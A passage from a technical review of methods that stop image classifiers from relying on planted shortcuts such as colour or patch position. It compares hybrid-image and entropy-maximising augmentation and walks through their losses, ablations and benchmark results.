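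Swapping helped only after the delay. With 1% counterexamples, ordinary training reached 52.1% accuracy on the digits, and training the two encoders without swapping reached 74.0%. Swapping from the beginning lowered accuracy to 72.3%, because the codes were not yet separate enough and the mixtures acted as noise. With the delay, swapping reached 81.7%.

Skipping the image avoids the work of training a generator, and leaves no cut edges or blurred patches that the classifier could use as a new shortcut. Making new hybrids only requires shuffling the codes. But nobody can inspect a hybrid to see whether it is still a 3, and unlike BiaSwap's images, it cannot be used to train a different network. A pair of codes may not correspond to a possible picture. Lee and colleagues trained a decoder to draw the hybrids, but only for illustration. They did not use its errors to adjust the encoders, so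 it could not correct a bad separation.

### Leakage between the codes

The quality of a hybrid image depends on how well the content code and the shortcut code are separated. If the content code of a red 3 also records the colour, swapping its shortcut code for that of a green 7 leaves the red in place. The classifier can still use the colour to predict "3", which is under-removal. If the shortcut code contains part of the 3's shape, the swap replaces that part with a piece of the 7 while the label stays "3". This is over-removal, and it also teaches the classifier to associate pieces of a 7 with the label "3".

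Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, generated hybrid images from Lee and colleagues' codes and found that swapping codes often changed the digit as well as its colour. They attribute this to shape information left in the shortcut code. Their own method changes the shortcut code only as much as is needed to change the biased classifier's prediction. It left the digits intact but sometimes made no visible change.

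Lee and colleagues measured leakage by giving trained classifiers mismatched codes. On the digits, the content classifier's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.4%. Colour doesn't predict the digit in a balanced test set, so the fall suggests that the shortcut code still held some information about shape. On the faces, accuracy hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the codes were separate, because the shortcut classifier had apparently not isolated gender. It identified gender only 49.0% of the time before the swap and 51.6% after it, no better than guessing. They acknowledge that complete disentanglement remains difficult when counterexamples are so scarce and attributes such as age and gender are closely tied.

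Vandenhirtz and colleagues reran Lee and colleagues' method, generating new random versions of each dataset instead of only varying the networks' starting weights. On digits with 1% counterexamples, it still beat Learning from Failure, by 76.3% to 68.9%. The results were worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each class of photograph usually comes with one kind of damage, such as frost or blur. With 5% counterexamples, Lee and colleagues had reported 51.1% for their method and 50.3% for Learning from Failure. In the rerun, their method scored 46.4%, below both Learning from Failure (55.8%) and ordinary training (46.9%).

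### Blending pixels in small datasets

Encoders and generators need a lot of data. Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, worked with 2,000 to 5,000 training images, of which 1 to 5% were counterexamples. With 3,000 coloured digits and 1% counterexamples, there are about three counterexamples per digit.

Their method trains a biased and a target classifier side by side, as Learning from Failure does. It picks the images in each batch with the highest weights as likely counterexamples and blends each with a typical image of the same class:

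hybrid = α · counterexample + (1 − α) · typical image.

Both images show the same class, so the label should remain correct without separating content from shortcut. But the blend doesn't replace the shortcut, since a green 3 mixed with a red 3 contains both colours and both strokes. For the digits, α was 0.9, so the hybrid was mostly the counterexample with a faint second digit over it. The biased classifier then weights each hybrid too, which reduces the influence of those in which the usual colour still dominates.

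When 5% of the 3,000 digits were counterexamples, Arora and Mazumder's blend raised accuracy from 58.7% with ordinary training to 74.6%. Learning from Failure reached 68.8%, and Lee and colleagues' method reached 67.4%. When Arora and Mazumder replaced their blend with Mixup or CutMix, two standard ways of combining images that also mix the labels, accuracy was only 53.4% with Mixup and 58.9% with CutMix.

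On 5,000 corrupted photographs with the same share of counterexamples, the method scored 41.2%, against 33.2% for Lee and colleagues' method and 30.8% for ordinary training. On 2,000 faces, it scored 63.9%, against 59.9% for ordinary training. For these two datasets, Arora and Mazumder first trained their network to predict how far an image had been rotated. They describe this extra training only for their own method, so some of the advantage may come from the rotation training and not from the hybrids.

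The method also selects likely counterexamples only roughly. On the digits, it always takes the top 5% of a batch. If only 1% of the images are counterexamples, then on average at least four in five of the selected images are typical, and blending two typical images produces another typical image.

### Moving content through a diffusion model

*DiffInject* (Ko, Jo and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier with generalised cross-entropy until it overfits, then takes the ten training images with the highest loss as counterexamples. It then uses a diffusion model to make more of them. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step.

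The network that removes the noise is a U-Net, and the features in its coarsest layer describe the picture's overall content. DiffInject first finds the noise from which the model would generate each of two images, a typical one and one of the ten. It then regenerates the typical image, mixing in the other image's coarsest features during the early steps. The mixing ratio runs from 0, which keeps the typical image's features, to 1, which replaces them. Ko and colleagues used 0.9 for digits, 0.7 for faces and 0.2 for cats and dogs.

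The hybrid takes its label from the high-loss image, so whether the label is accurate depends on how much of that image's content is transferred. If a typical image of a dog received only a few of a cat's features, the result could be a dog labeled "cat". Ko and colleagues report that some hybrids had visible faults, such as mixed black and white fur where it should have been dark. They kept these images in the training set to avoid selecting only the good ones, and suggest that the mixed fur may have helped by adding variety.

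The results were best on real photographs. With 1% counterexamples, accuracy on a balanced set of faces rose from 60.7% to 81.9%, and on cats and dogs, where fur colour was the shortcut, from 73.0% to 82.4%. But the diffusion model had an advantage because it had been trained on the standard collections behind these benchmarks, and the standard face collection has many more young men and old women than the biased set. Learning from Failure and Lee and colleagues' method used only the biased set.

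The table compares the four methods at 1% counterexamples, with each paper's own figures for ordinary training and Learning from Failure (LfF).

| Method | Digits: ordinary | Digits: LfF | Digits: hybrids | Corrupted photos: ordinary | Corrupted photos: LfF | Corrupted photos: hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiaSwap | 48.8% | 70.1% | 83.7% | 24.5% | 29.3% | 32.5% |
| Code swapping | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
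| Pixel blending, small datasets | 39.5% | 43.7% | 48.9% | 25.0% | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| DiffInject | 32.6% | 74.2% | 85.6% | 23.6% | 33.6% | 28.2% |

Only scores in the same row can be safely compared. Even on full-sized sets of digits, ordinary training scored from 32.6% to 52.1%, and the papers did not all damage the photographs in the same ways.

None of the methods came close to the accuracy of about 80% that Nam and colleagues reached on Corrupted CIFAR-10 by training on balanced data. The damage in this dataset covers the whole photograph and alters the same pixels as the object. DiffInject's hybrids failed to reproduce it, and with 5% counterexamples they lowered accuracy to 33.1%, from 41.7% with ordinary training. In the same comparison, AmpliBias, an earlier method that trains a generator on a few likely counterexamples, scored 46.0% with 1% counterexamples.

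### Why hybrids need counterexamples

BiaSwap depends on counterexamples because of how it pairs images. Its published examples join two images of the same class, such as a young woman and a young man. Typical 3s are red, so swapping styles between two of them gives another red 3. When Kim and colleagues stopped sorting the images before pairing them, most pairs joined two typical images, and accuracy on the digits fell from 86.0% to 43.0%.

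They also tested BiaSwap on photographs of six actions, each in its usual setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. The training set has no labelled counterexamples, so the sorting picked out less typical images, such as climbers with a lot of sky behind them. Accuracy in unusual settings rose from 49.6% to 52.4%. Learning from Failure, which doesn't generate images, reached 52.1%.

Lee and colleagues' method can pair a red 3 with a green 7, so in principle it could create a green 3 from typical images alone. But learning the codes is difficult. If every 3 is red, a content code that records only "red" lets the content classifier predict "3" whatever shortcut code it receives. Shuffling the shortcut codes doesn't penalise this, so the only penalty comes from real counterexamples, which get higher weights. Duboudin and colleagues, who use hybrids as a step towards entropic images, work with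 coloured digits that have no such counterexamples.

DiffInject would still find ten images with the highest loss in such a dataset, but they would be badly drawn red 3s or mislabelled digits. Injecting their content would spread those oddities through the training set.

Hybrids can also lower accuracy when counterexamples are common. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' tests on digits with 20% counterexamples, ordinary training scored 94.9%, Lee and colleagues' method 90.9% and Learning from Failure 70.2%. With that many counterexamples, colour is probably no longer easier to learn than shape, so a method that removes whatever the biased classifier learns may remove some of the shape information.

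### Finding the shortcut since 2025

Counterexamples are useful for creating hybrids but make the shortcut harder to find. *Diffusing DeBias* points out that they act like mislabeled images when the biased classifier trains, and that removing them all would in principle give a better shortcut detector. But removing them requires knowing which images they are.

Newer work tries to improve the detector in other ways. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a diffusion model to split images into separate concepts before training the biased classifier. It then treats the concepts that activate the classifier most strongly as the shortcut, and these are easier to interpret than a heat map or a high loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that a single network's features give incomplete and noisy evidence,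 because a shortcut that is hard to detect in one set of features may be obvious in another. They divide each class into groups using several sets of features and combine the results.

*BiasEdit* (2026) also creates counterexamples, but it does not rely on the few already in the training set to supply the new shortcut. It detects attributes that are correlated with a class, such as crosswalks in photographs of pedestrians, and edits the images directly to break the correlation. The edits can change the class as well as the shortcut, and when they change the class, the label has to change too.

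## How entropy-maximising images are generated

BiaSwap, code swapping and DiffInject all rely on the few counterexamples in the training set. Duboudin and colleagues designed their method for training sets with none, such as coloured digits in which every 3 is red and every 7 is green. The method treats whatever an ordinary classifier learns as the shortcut and trains a second network to record everything else in the image. A decoder combines the shortcut with this other information, first into hybrids and then into entropic images, whose shortcut should no longer indicate any class.

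### Two classifiers, an encoder and a decoder

The method trains four networks. The classifiers C₀ and C_f have the same architecture but learn from different images. The decoder returns six colour channels instead of the usual three, so it produces two images at once, D_R and D_H.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, C₀ | Image | Class probabilities |
| F₀, the feature layers of C₀ | Image | Features that carry the shortcut |
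| Encoder, E | Image | Content code |
| Decoder, output D_R | Content code and F₀ features | Reconstruction or hybrid |
| Decoder, output D_H | Content code and F₀ features | Entropic image |
| Final classifier, C_f | Image | Class probabilities |

C₀ is trained normally, on the original images only, so it can be trained first and then frozen, or trained alongside the other networks. On the coloured digits it learns the colours, and F₀ turns a red 3 into features that encode little more than "red". The encoder E should then encode the rest, such as the stroke's shape and slant.

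In the small version of the method, the layer sizes give E a code of 18,432 values for each image, six times as many as the image itself has. That is enough to hold a complete copy of the red 3, including its colour, so only the training losses can remove the colour from the code.

The large version uses ResNet-18 classifiers and splits a U-Net into an encoder and a decoder. F₀'s features enter the decoder at its coarsest level, where they are resized to match E's code and stacked with it. BiaSwap instead applies a style by rescaling the content features. Duboudin and colleagues chose stacking because it is simpler and helps the decoder learn where things are in the image. This matters when the shortcut is a position, such as a red patch that sits in a different place for each class.

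### Separating the colour from the shape

The first loss trains E and D_R on pairs of images. Let x₁ be the red 3 and x₂ a green 7, which the program finds by shuffling the batch. The hybrid combines the code of one with the features of the other:

h = D_R(E(x₁), F₀(x₂)).

With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten random pairs join different classes. Most hybrids therefore get the shortcut of another class, even though the training set has no counterexamples. The loss is

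L_R = α · |D_R(E(x₁), F₀(x₁)) − x₁| + β · |E(h) − E(x₁)| + γ · CE(C₀(x₂), C₀(h)).

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, the Greek letters are weights, and CE(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i is the cross-entropy between two predictions.

The α term requires the decoder to rebuild the red 3 from that image's own code and features, so the code or the features must keep details such as the slant of the stroke. With this term alone, E could store the whole picture and the decoder could ignore F₀. Combining the red 3's code with the green 7's features would then return the same red 3.

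The γ term penalises this by comparing C₀'s prediction for the hybrid with its prediction for the green 7. Suppose C₀ gives the green 7 a probability of 0.99 for "7" and spreads the remainder evenly. If the hybrid is still red and C₀ gives it 0.99 for "3", the term is 6.79. If the hybrid turns green and gets the same prediction as the 7, the term drops to 0.08. The decoder therefore has to take the colour from F₀(x₂). Because the target is C₀'s prediction, the term transfers whatever property C₀ responds to, without anyone having to name it.

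The γ term would be just as low for a green smudge as for a green 3. The β term prevents this by requiring E to give the hybrid the same code as the red 3, so the hybrid has to keep the original's stroke. The β term also makes E ignore colour, since the codes of a green hybrid and a red original can't match otherwise. Without this term, E could keep storing "red" and the decoder could override it each time.

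Neither classifier is trained on this loss. If C₀ were, it could reduce the γ term to zero by making the same confident prediction for every image.

When every 3 is red, Lee and colleagues' content encoder can record only colour, whereas E has to encode the shape of the 3. The decoder needs the shape and F₀ does not contain it, even though C₀ did not need it.

### How the separation can fail

All three terms can be low without separating the features. If F₀'s features contained enough detail to rebuild the whole picture, E could return the same code for every image. The decoder would then draw everything from F₀, and the hybrid of the red 3 and the green 7 would be the green 7. The method therefore relies on C₀ having discarded most of the information about shape. This is plausible for a network that classifies by colour, but less so for one that uses several cues. The U-Net probably helps,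 since its direct connections make fine detail easier to get from E than from F₀'s coarse features.

The γ term also allows adversarial changes. It requires C₀ to classify the hybrid as a 7, and pixel changes too small to notice might achieve this while the digit stayed red. C₀ never trains on hybrids, so it does not learn to resist such changes. However, a person can look at the hybrids and check whether the colour has changed.

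*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) also handles training sets that lack counterexamples, but it doesn't generate edited images. It uses a generative model only to split each image into separate codes, then trains a classifier on those codes with an extra loss that suppresses the classifier's response to the shortcut. The paper describes an earlier method, Chroma-VAE, that discards the shortcut part of the code and classifies images by their nearest neighbours in the remaining part.

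### From a hybrid to an entropic image

The hybrid of the red 3 and the green 7 still has a colour that C₀ links to one class. The decoder's other output, D_H, should give the 3 a colour that points to no class. It receives the code and features of a single image,

x_H = D_H(E(x), F₀(x)),

and trains on the loss

L_H = ε · U(C_f(x_H)) + μ · |x_H − average hybrid| + ν · |E(x_H) − E(x)|.

U measures how far C_f's prediction is from giving every class the same probability. The ε term is the one that erases patterns tied to a particular class. Duboudin and colleagues reason that an image without such patterns is unlikely to contain the original shortcut. But the term does not distinguish colour from shape, and a plain black square would satisfy it perfectly.

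The ν term preserves content by penalising any edit that changes E's code. If E ignores colour, D_H can recolour the 3 without penalty from this term, but erasing part of the stroke adds to the loss. In the paper's formulation, L_H adjusts only the decoder. If it also adjusted E, training could lower the ν term by making E encode less information.

The μ term compares the entropic image with hybrids that combine the content of the red 3 with the shortcuts of random training images. This keeps the stroke and background in place while drawing the colour towards a blend of the class colours.

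The decoder's structure also constrains the edits, because D_R and D_H share every layer except the last. In the small version, the last layer builds both images from the same 32 feature maps. Going by its layer sizes, the decoder has about 319,000 weights, of which only 867 are used solely for the entropic image. The feature maps have to retain the shape of the 3 because D_R needs it for the reconstruction. To turn the 3 into an 8, D_H would need maps that contain the missing strokes. However, D_H can still produce a blank image by setting its 864 connection weights to zero. The shared layers make some harmful edits difficult, but the μ and ν terms are still needed.

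### Measuring the edit from the average hybrid

Minderer and colleagues measure an edit by its distance from the original image, and say that which reconstruction loss to use is a question for future research. Duboudin and colleagues change the reference image, which makes a large difference when colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

Suppose the red 3 covers 150 pixels on a black background, and the average of the ten class colours is mid-grey. Changing a pixel from red (1, 0, 0) to grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives an absolute difference of 1.5, or 225 for the whole digit. Painting the digit black gives a difference of 1 per pixel, or 150 for the whole digit, so by this measure erasing the digit changes the original image less than recolouring it does.

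The order reverses when the penalty is measured from the average hybrid, which is a grey 3. The recoloured digit then has a penalty of zero, while the black square and the unedited red 3 each have a penalty of 225. This helps to explain why penalising changes to the original image worked so poorly on the coloured digits.

If the hybrids keep some of their original colour, their average does too. For example, if each hybrid keeps a fifth of its original colour and green is (0, 1, 0), the average hybrid is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) for a red 3 and (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) for a green 7. Both look greyish, but the remaining tint still reveals the class. The μ term alone would preserve this tint, but C_f can learn to detect it, and the ε term then pushes D_H to remove it.

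At each step, the program compares the entropic image with a single hybrid, made using a new random x₂, and never computes the average itself. Duboudin and colleagues expect these repeated comparisons to lead to the average. They do if the penalty squares the differences, but absolute differences lead to the median. (The formula averages the outputs of D_H, but the text describes hybrids from D_R.)

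Suppose a colour channel has the value 1 in three of the ten class colours and 0 in the other seven. If the entropic image has the value v in that channel, the expected penalty is

0.3 · (1 − v) + 0.7 · v = 0.3 + 0.4v,

which is lowest at v = 0, although the average is 0.3. If all three channels were dark in most of the class colours, the μ term would pull the whole digit towards black, and on a black background the digit would disappear. The ν term would then have to preserve the digit against both of the others. The result may therefore depend on the class colours, which Duboudin and colleagues say only were all fairly different from one another.

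### The uniform-target loss

For N classes, the measure of uniformity in the ε term is

U(p) = −(1/N) Σ log p_i.

U is the cross-entropy between a uniform target and C_f's prediction, which is the loss C_f would have if the correct label gave each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. Duboudin and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the entropy of C_f's prediction. Minimising U has the same optimum, a probability of 1/N for every class, but the two measures have different values and gradients elsewhere.

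The table shows both for ten classes when one class has the given probability and the other nine share the rest equally. The gradients are with respect to the score of the first class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

| Probability of first class | Entropy | Uniform-target loss | Gradient size, entropy | Gradient size, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
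| 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.67 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 4.06 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 6.12 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 8.19 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The gradient of the entropy is, up to sign, p₁(log p₁ + H), and that of the uniform-target loss is p₁ − 1/N. As C_f becomes certain, the first shrinks towards zero and the second approaches 0.9. At the start of adversarial training, D_H still draws red 3s and C_f is almost certain of their class, so maximising the true entropy would give D_H a very small gradient, much like the reversed loss that Minderer and colleagues considered for their lens. Their least-likely loss also has a strong gradient, but D_H could minimise it by giving the 3 the colour of another class, which would not reduce the uniform-target loss.

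The two measures can rank the same pair of images differently. Suppose C_f gives one image a probability of 0.9 for "3" and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits. It gives another image 0.496 for "3", 0.496 for "8" and 0.001 for each of the other digits. The second image has the higher entropy, 0.75 against 0.54, but it is worse by the uniform-target loss, at 5.67 against 4.06. This loss rises steeply as the probability of any class approaches zero, and eight digits have a probability of only 0.001 for the second image.

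The exact relation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ a_i log(a_i / b_i), which measures how much a distribution b differs from a distribution a. Writing u for the uniform distribution,

U(p) = ln N + KL(u‖p), and H(p) = ln N − KL(p‖u).

The KL divergence between the uniform distribution u and the model's predicted distribution p generally changes when the two are swapped. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) links KL(u‖p) to label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of each training label's weight to the other classes. The reverse, KL(p‖u), penalises confident predictions. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives the link between KL(p‖u) and entropy.

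Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, use the uniform-target loss to train a classifier not to be confident about unfamiliar inputs. For example, they train a digit classifier on ordinary digits with their usual labels and on letters with the uniform target. They prove that the loss is lowest when all classes have the same probability, and note that it is not exactly the same as entropy. Their method changes the classifier and not the images, whereas in the ε term D_H changes the image while C_f stays fixed.

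### Why the adversary needs a classifier that keeps learning

C₀ never trains on edited images, so D_H could minimise the uniform-target loss by changing the shortcut instead of removing it. For example, it could give each class its own unfamiliar shade, such as dull brown for 3s and dull purple for 7s. If C₀ could not assign either shade to a class, the loss would be at its minimum of 2.30, but any classifier trained on these images could still identify the digit from its shade. Swapping the class colours would not work, because C₀ would confidently classify a green 3 as a 7, which the uniform target penalises.

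C_f trains on the images D_H produces, with their original labels. Once brown reliably indicates a 3, C_f becomes confident about brown 3s, which raises the uniform-target loss, and D_H has to change the shade again. C_f can learn to use colour as long as the shades differ between classes, so it has to rely on shape alone only when all the digits have the same colour.

*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of contest earlier for a different problem, which was training a network to recognise objects in photographs from more than one source, such as Amazon product pictures and webcam images. One classifier learns to predict the source from the network's features. The feature network then adjusts to bring that classifier's prediction closer to uniform, and the two updates alternate. The classifier has to keep retraining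 because the aim is to find features from which even the best classifier can't predict the source well.

In Tzeng and colleagues' method, making the predictions completely uniform does no harm in itself, because recognising a mug does not require knowing which camera photographed it. C_f, however, predicts the digit itself, so if D_H made C_f's predictions completely uniform, the entropic images would contain nothing that C_f could use to recognise a 3.

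If the adversarial training works, C_f can therefore classify the entropic images correctly by the end. If it assigns the grey 3 a probability of 0.99 of being a "3", the uniform-target loss is 6.12, far above its minimum. D_H could still lower this loss by damaging the stroke, but the preserving terms, μ and ν, should stop the edit before then by adding a penalty larger than the reduction in loss.

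*BiasAdv* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) attacks a biased model to add images that behave like counterexamples to the shortcut. Changing the shortcut is enough for this, so a 3 in the colour that 7s usually have would be ideal.

### Original images in the final classifier's training

C_f trains on both the original and the entropic images, so that it also learns any shortcut that is a valid cue. The originals are probably also useful because C_f classifies ordinary photographs after training, without the encoder or decoder, so it should not learn only from images with the decoder's blur and colouring. The originals may also prevent the oscillation that Müller and colleagues saw with their lens, because C_f continues to respond to red as long as it trains on red 3s.

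C_f never trains on an image whose shortcut and content disagree, a drawback shared by Müller and colleagues' use of unedited images. In a green 3, for example, the colour indicates "7" and the shape indicates "3", and nothing in the training images determines which C_f will follow. The hybrids contain this conflict, but Duboudin and colleagues use them only to train the encoder and decoder.

### Entropy that pushes images away from the training data

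High entropy does not have to remove a shortcut. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, use it to make training images differ more from the originals, so that a classifier copes better with unfamiliar data. They have no encoder or decoder. A program changes the pixels of each image directly, in small steps that raise

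CE(y, p) + β · H(p) − γ · ‖z − z₀‖².

Here p is the current classifier's prediction for the altered image, CE(y, p) is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the original label y, and H is the true entropy. The features fed to the classifier's last layer are z for the altered image and z₀ for the original. The program adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. For handwritten digits, the classifier trained for 100 steps, the program altered the images in 15 steps, and the whole cycle ran three times.

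The first two parts of this objective favour different edits. If the classifier labels an edited 3 as "7" with probability 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits, the cross-entropy is 6.80 and the entropy is 0.08. With the entropy weighted by β = 10, the value Zhao and colleagues used for digits, the total is about 7.6. A uniform prediction has a lower cross-entropy, 2.30, but a total of 25.3, so the entropy term favours edits that make the classifier uncertain over edits that make it confidently wrong.

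The feature penalty protects almost the opposite of what E's code protects. The prediction depends on the image only through z, so any edit that changes the prediction must also change z. If the classifier uses only colour, z records colour, and the penalty discourages changes to the shortcut. Damage to the stroke would not affect z, so it would not be penalised, but it would not change the prediction either. E's code is meant to record everything except the shortcut, so the ν term lets D_H change the colour but discourages changes to the stroke.

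Zhao and colleagues derive their entropy term from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network should keep only the information about its input that it needs for the task. When they alter images, they instead aim to increase the information in z, so that the altered image is hard for the current model to compress. This information is too difficult to compute, so they use a lower bound, the entropy of the predicted class across the whole dataset, which they approximate with the average entropy of the individual predictions.

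These two entropies can be very different. If a classifier is certain about every image and the ten digits are equally common, the entropy across the dataset is at its maximum of 2.30, while the average entropy of single images is zero. The program raises the average for single images, so the edits make the classifier less certain about each image, whether or not they increase the information in z.

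In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other collections of digits. The middle column gives the results for adversarial augmentation without the entropy term.

| Test digits | Ordinary training | Adversarial images | With entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32.0% | 35.7% | 42.0% |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 56.0% | 58.7% | 64.0% |
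| Synthetic digits (SYN) | 43.9% | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Postal digits (USPS) | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% |

The entropy term raised accuracy on the three collections that look least like MNIST, but slightly lowered it on the postal digits, which closely resemble MNIST. None of these training sets had a planted shortcut, so the results do not show whether the method could recover the shape of a digit that always appears in the same colour.

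Zhao and colleagues also tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage. Averaged over four network architectures, accuracy was 71.0% with ordinary training, 75.1% with adversarial augmentation and 80.5% with the entropy term added. The gains were mostly against high-frequency damage, which changes fine detail, and reached about 25 points for glass blur and three kinds of noise. Accuracy fell slightly for fog, brightness and contrast, which alter the tone of the whole picture. A tint across the whole image is more like these three than like noise, so the method may do little against a shortcut based on a tint.

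## What the entropy method recovers, and what happens when its weight is wrong

Duboudin and colleagues built three datasets to test whether high-entropy images help a classifier learn features it would otherwise ignore in favor of a shortcut. In each dataset, a shortcut identifies the class of every training image.

### Three planted shortcuts

Besides the coloured digits, the other two of the three datasets use CIFAR-10 photographs with an added 5-by-5-pixel patch. In the coloured-patch set, the patch is always in the top left corner and its colour matches the class. In the placed-patch set, the patch is always red and its position matches the class, such as top left for planes and bottom right for horses.

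Each dataset has two held-out sets. The validation images have the same shortcut as the training images. The test images all share one neutral version of the shortcut, either the average of the ten colours or, for the placed patch, an average of the ten patches, so a classifier can score well on them only by recognising the digit or object. Duboudin and colleagues chose their settings without using the test images and averaged the results over three runs.

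The table gives ResNet-18 results with standard deviations. The last column is for the same network trained normally on the original images, which have no shortcut.

| Dataset | Ordinary, validation | Ordinary, test | Entropy method, validation | Entropy method, test | Trained on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100% | 18.8 ± 7.4% | 99.8 ± 0.2% | 97.3 ± 0.8% | 99.4% |
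| Coloured patch | 100% | 10.3 ± 0.5% | 93.8 ± 1.3% | 78.9 ± 0.3% | 77.4% |
| Placed patch | 100% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 98.0 ± 0.6% | 75.6 ± 3.8% | 77.4% |

None of the nine other methods tested came close. On all three test sets, the best of them used both dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on features that tend to be active together. It reached 27.2%, 21.6% and 26.3%, and its validation accuracy on the placed patch fell to 67.9%.

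With the entropy method, the classifier came within about two points of the network trained on the original digits and photographs. On the coloured patch it did 1.5 points better. Duboudin and colleagues used no standard image alterations such as cropping, so the generated copies may have helped by adding variety. The improvement therefore does not mean that the edited images contain more information than the originals.

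### What the two accuracies show together

A classifier that ignored the patch would score about the same on validation and test images. The entropy method's classifier scored 14.9 points higher on validation than on test images for the coloured patch, and 22.4 points higher for the placed patch, so it still uses the patch when the patch is informative. Its test accuracy shows that it has also learned to recognise the objects, as Duboudin and colleagues intended.

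The neutral test images don't show what the classifier does when the two cues conflict, as in a photograph of a horse with the patch in the corner used for planes.

The choice of test colour may also favour the method. Training pushes the entropic images towards a blend of the class colours, and the test digits all have the average of those colours. The final classifier has therefore probably trained on digits much like the test digits, whereas the other methods' training images don't include the average colour. Digits in randomly chosen class colours would be a harder test.

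### Removing one part of the method at a time

To find out which parts of the method matter, Duboudin and colleagues repeated the experiments with a LeNet, a small network with two convolutional layers. On the original images, this network reaches 99.2% on the digits and 72.8% on the photographs.

In one version, they removed the disentangling step, so there were no hybrids and no separate code for the shortcut. The editing network was trained only to make the classifier's predictions uniform and to keep the edited image close to the original pixels. They varied the weight of the entropy term, ε, and kept that of the pixel penalty at 1. In another version, they kept the disentangling step and removed the entropy term. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

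| Version | Coloured digits | Coloured patch | Placed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disentangling, ε = 0.0001 | 67.1% | 63.5% | 12.1% |
| No disentangling, ε = 0.001 | 63.6% | 69.3% | 53.5% |
| No disentangling, ε = 0.01 | 31.2% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| No disentangling, ε = 0.1 | 49.1% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
| No disentangling, ε = 1 | 25.6% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| No entropy term | 97.7% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| Full method | 98.4% | 69.2% | 67.3% |

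On the placed patch, the lowest and highest weights both gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training (15.5%), but for opposite reasons. At ε = 0.0001, the edits removed too little, so the patch still identified the class. From ε = 0.01 upwards, the edits started to destroy too much, as the generated images show. Once the object is gone, the classifier can learn nothing about it from the edited images, and it can still predict the class of the original images from the patch alone. A person can tell these two failures apart by looking at the images, but not from test accuracy alone.

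The best weight for the placed patch was 0.01, even though the images were already losing some content at that weight. Accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 53.5% at 0.001, so the benefit of removing more of the patch must have outweighed the extra damage. Accuracy was still 12.5 points lower than that of the network trained on the original photographs.

A rough calculation shows how ε limits the amount of editing. Suppose the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.999. Making its prediction uniform lowers the uniform-target loss from 8.19 to 2.30, and this reduction of 5.89 is multiplied by ε in the total loss. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. If the code averages the pixel differences over the image's 3,072 colour values, as such small weights suggest, then changing one pixel by 0.5 in each channel adds 1.5 / 3,072, or about 0.0005, to the total loss.

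At ε = 0.001, the gain therefore offsets the penalty for changing about 12 pixels, roughly half the patch. At 0.01 it offsets the penalty for about 120 pixels, and at 0.1 for about 1,200, more than the 1,024 in the whole image. At ε = 1, the gain exceeds the largest possible pixel penalty, which is 2, so the penalty can no longer prevent any pixel from changing. The calculation is less accurate for low weights. It allows only about one pixel to change at ε = 0.0001, but accuracy on the coloured patch was already 63.5%.

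On the digits, no weight worked well without disentangling. Duboudin and colleagues attribute this to the colour covering the whole digit. Accuracy was highest at the lowest weight they tried, so a lower one might have done better. They report no measure of variation for these runs, so the rise in accuracy from 31.2% at a weight of 0.01 to 49.1% at 0.1 may be due to chance.

### Without the entropy term

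Without the entropy term, the decoder learns only to make each image resemble an average hybrid. On the digits, this was enough to reach 97.7% accuracy, because averaging hybrids of different colours already hides the class colour. The full method reached 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the entropy term added little or nothing there.

On the placed patch, the red square turned into a brown one in the same position. The classifier could still infer the class from the position, so accuracy was only 17.3%. The remaining loss did not require the decoder to fill the square with plausible background. Duboudin and colleagues could have added a network that checks whether patches look realistic, but decided that the entropy term was effective enough.

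On the coloured patch, the disentangling was imperfect and the edited images kept some of the original colour. Accuracy was 16.0%, although a person might hardly notice the remaining tint.

The method thus needs disentangling on the digits and the entropy term on the coloured patch, and clearly needs both only on the placed patch. Duboudin and colleagues write that removing disentangling lowers accuracy on all three datasets, but on the coloured patch it was 69.3% without disentangling at the best weight, against 69.2% for the full method. This result fits the budget argument, since a small patch in a fixed place is the easiest shortcut to remove by limiting pixel changes.

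Disentangling may also make the weight easier to choose. Without it, the best weight was 0.0001 for the digits, 0.001 for the coloured patch and 0.01 for the placed patch. The full method used 0.001 for all three. However, the full method is still sensitive to the choice. Duboudin and colleagues describe its accuracy as only moderately sensitive to the other weights and single out the entropy weight as the exception, but they publish no comparison of different entropy weights for the full method.

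### Choosing the weight from the loss curve

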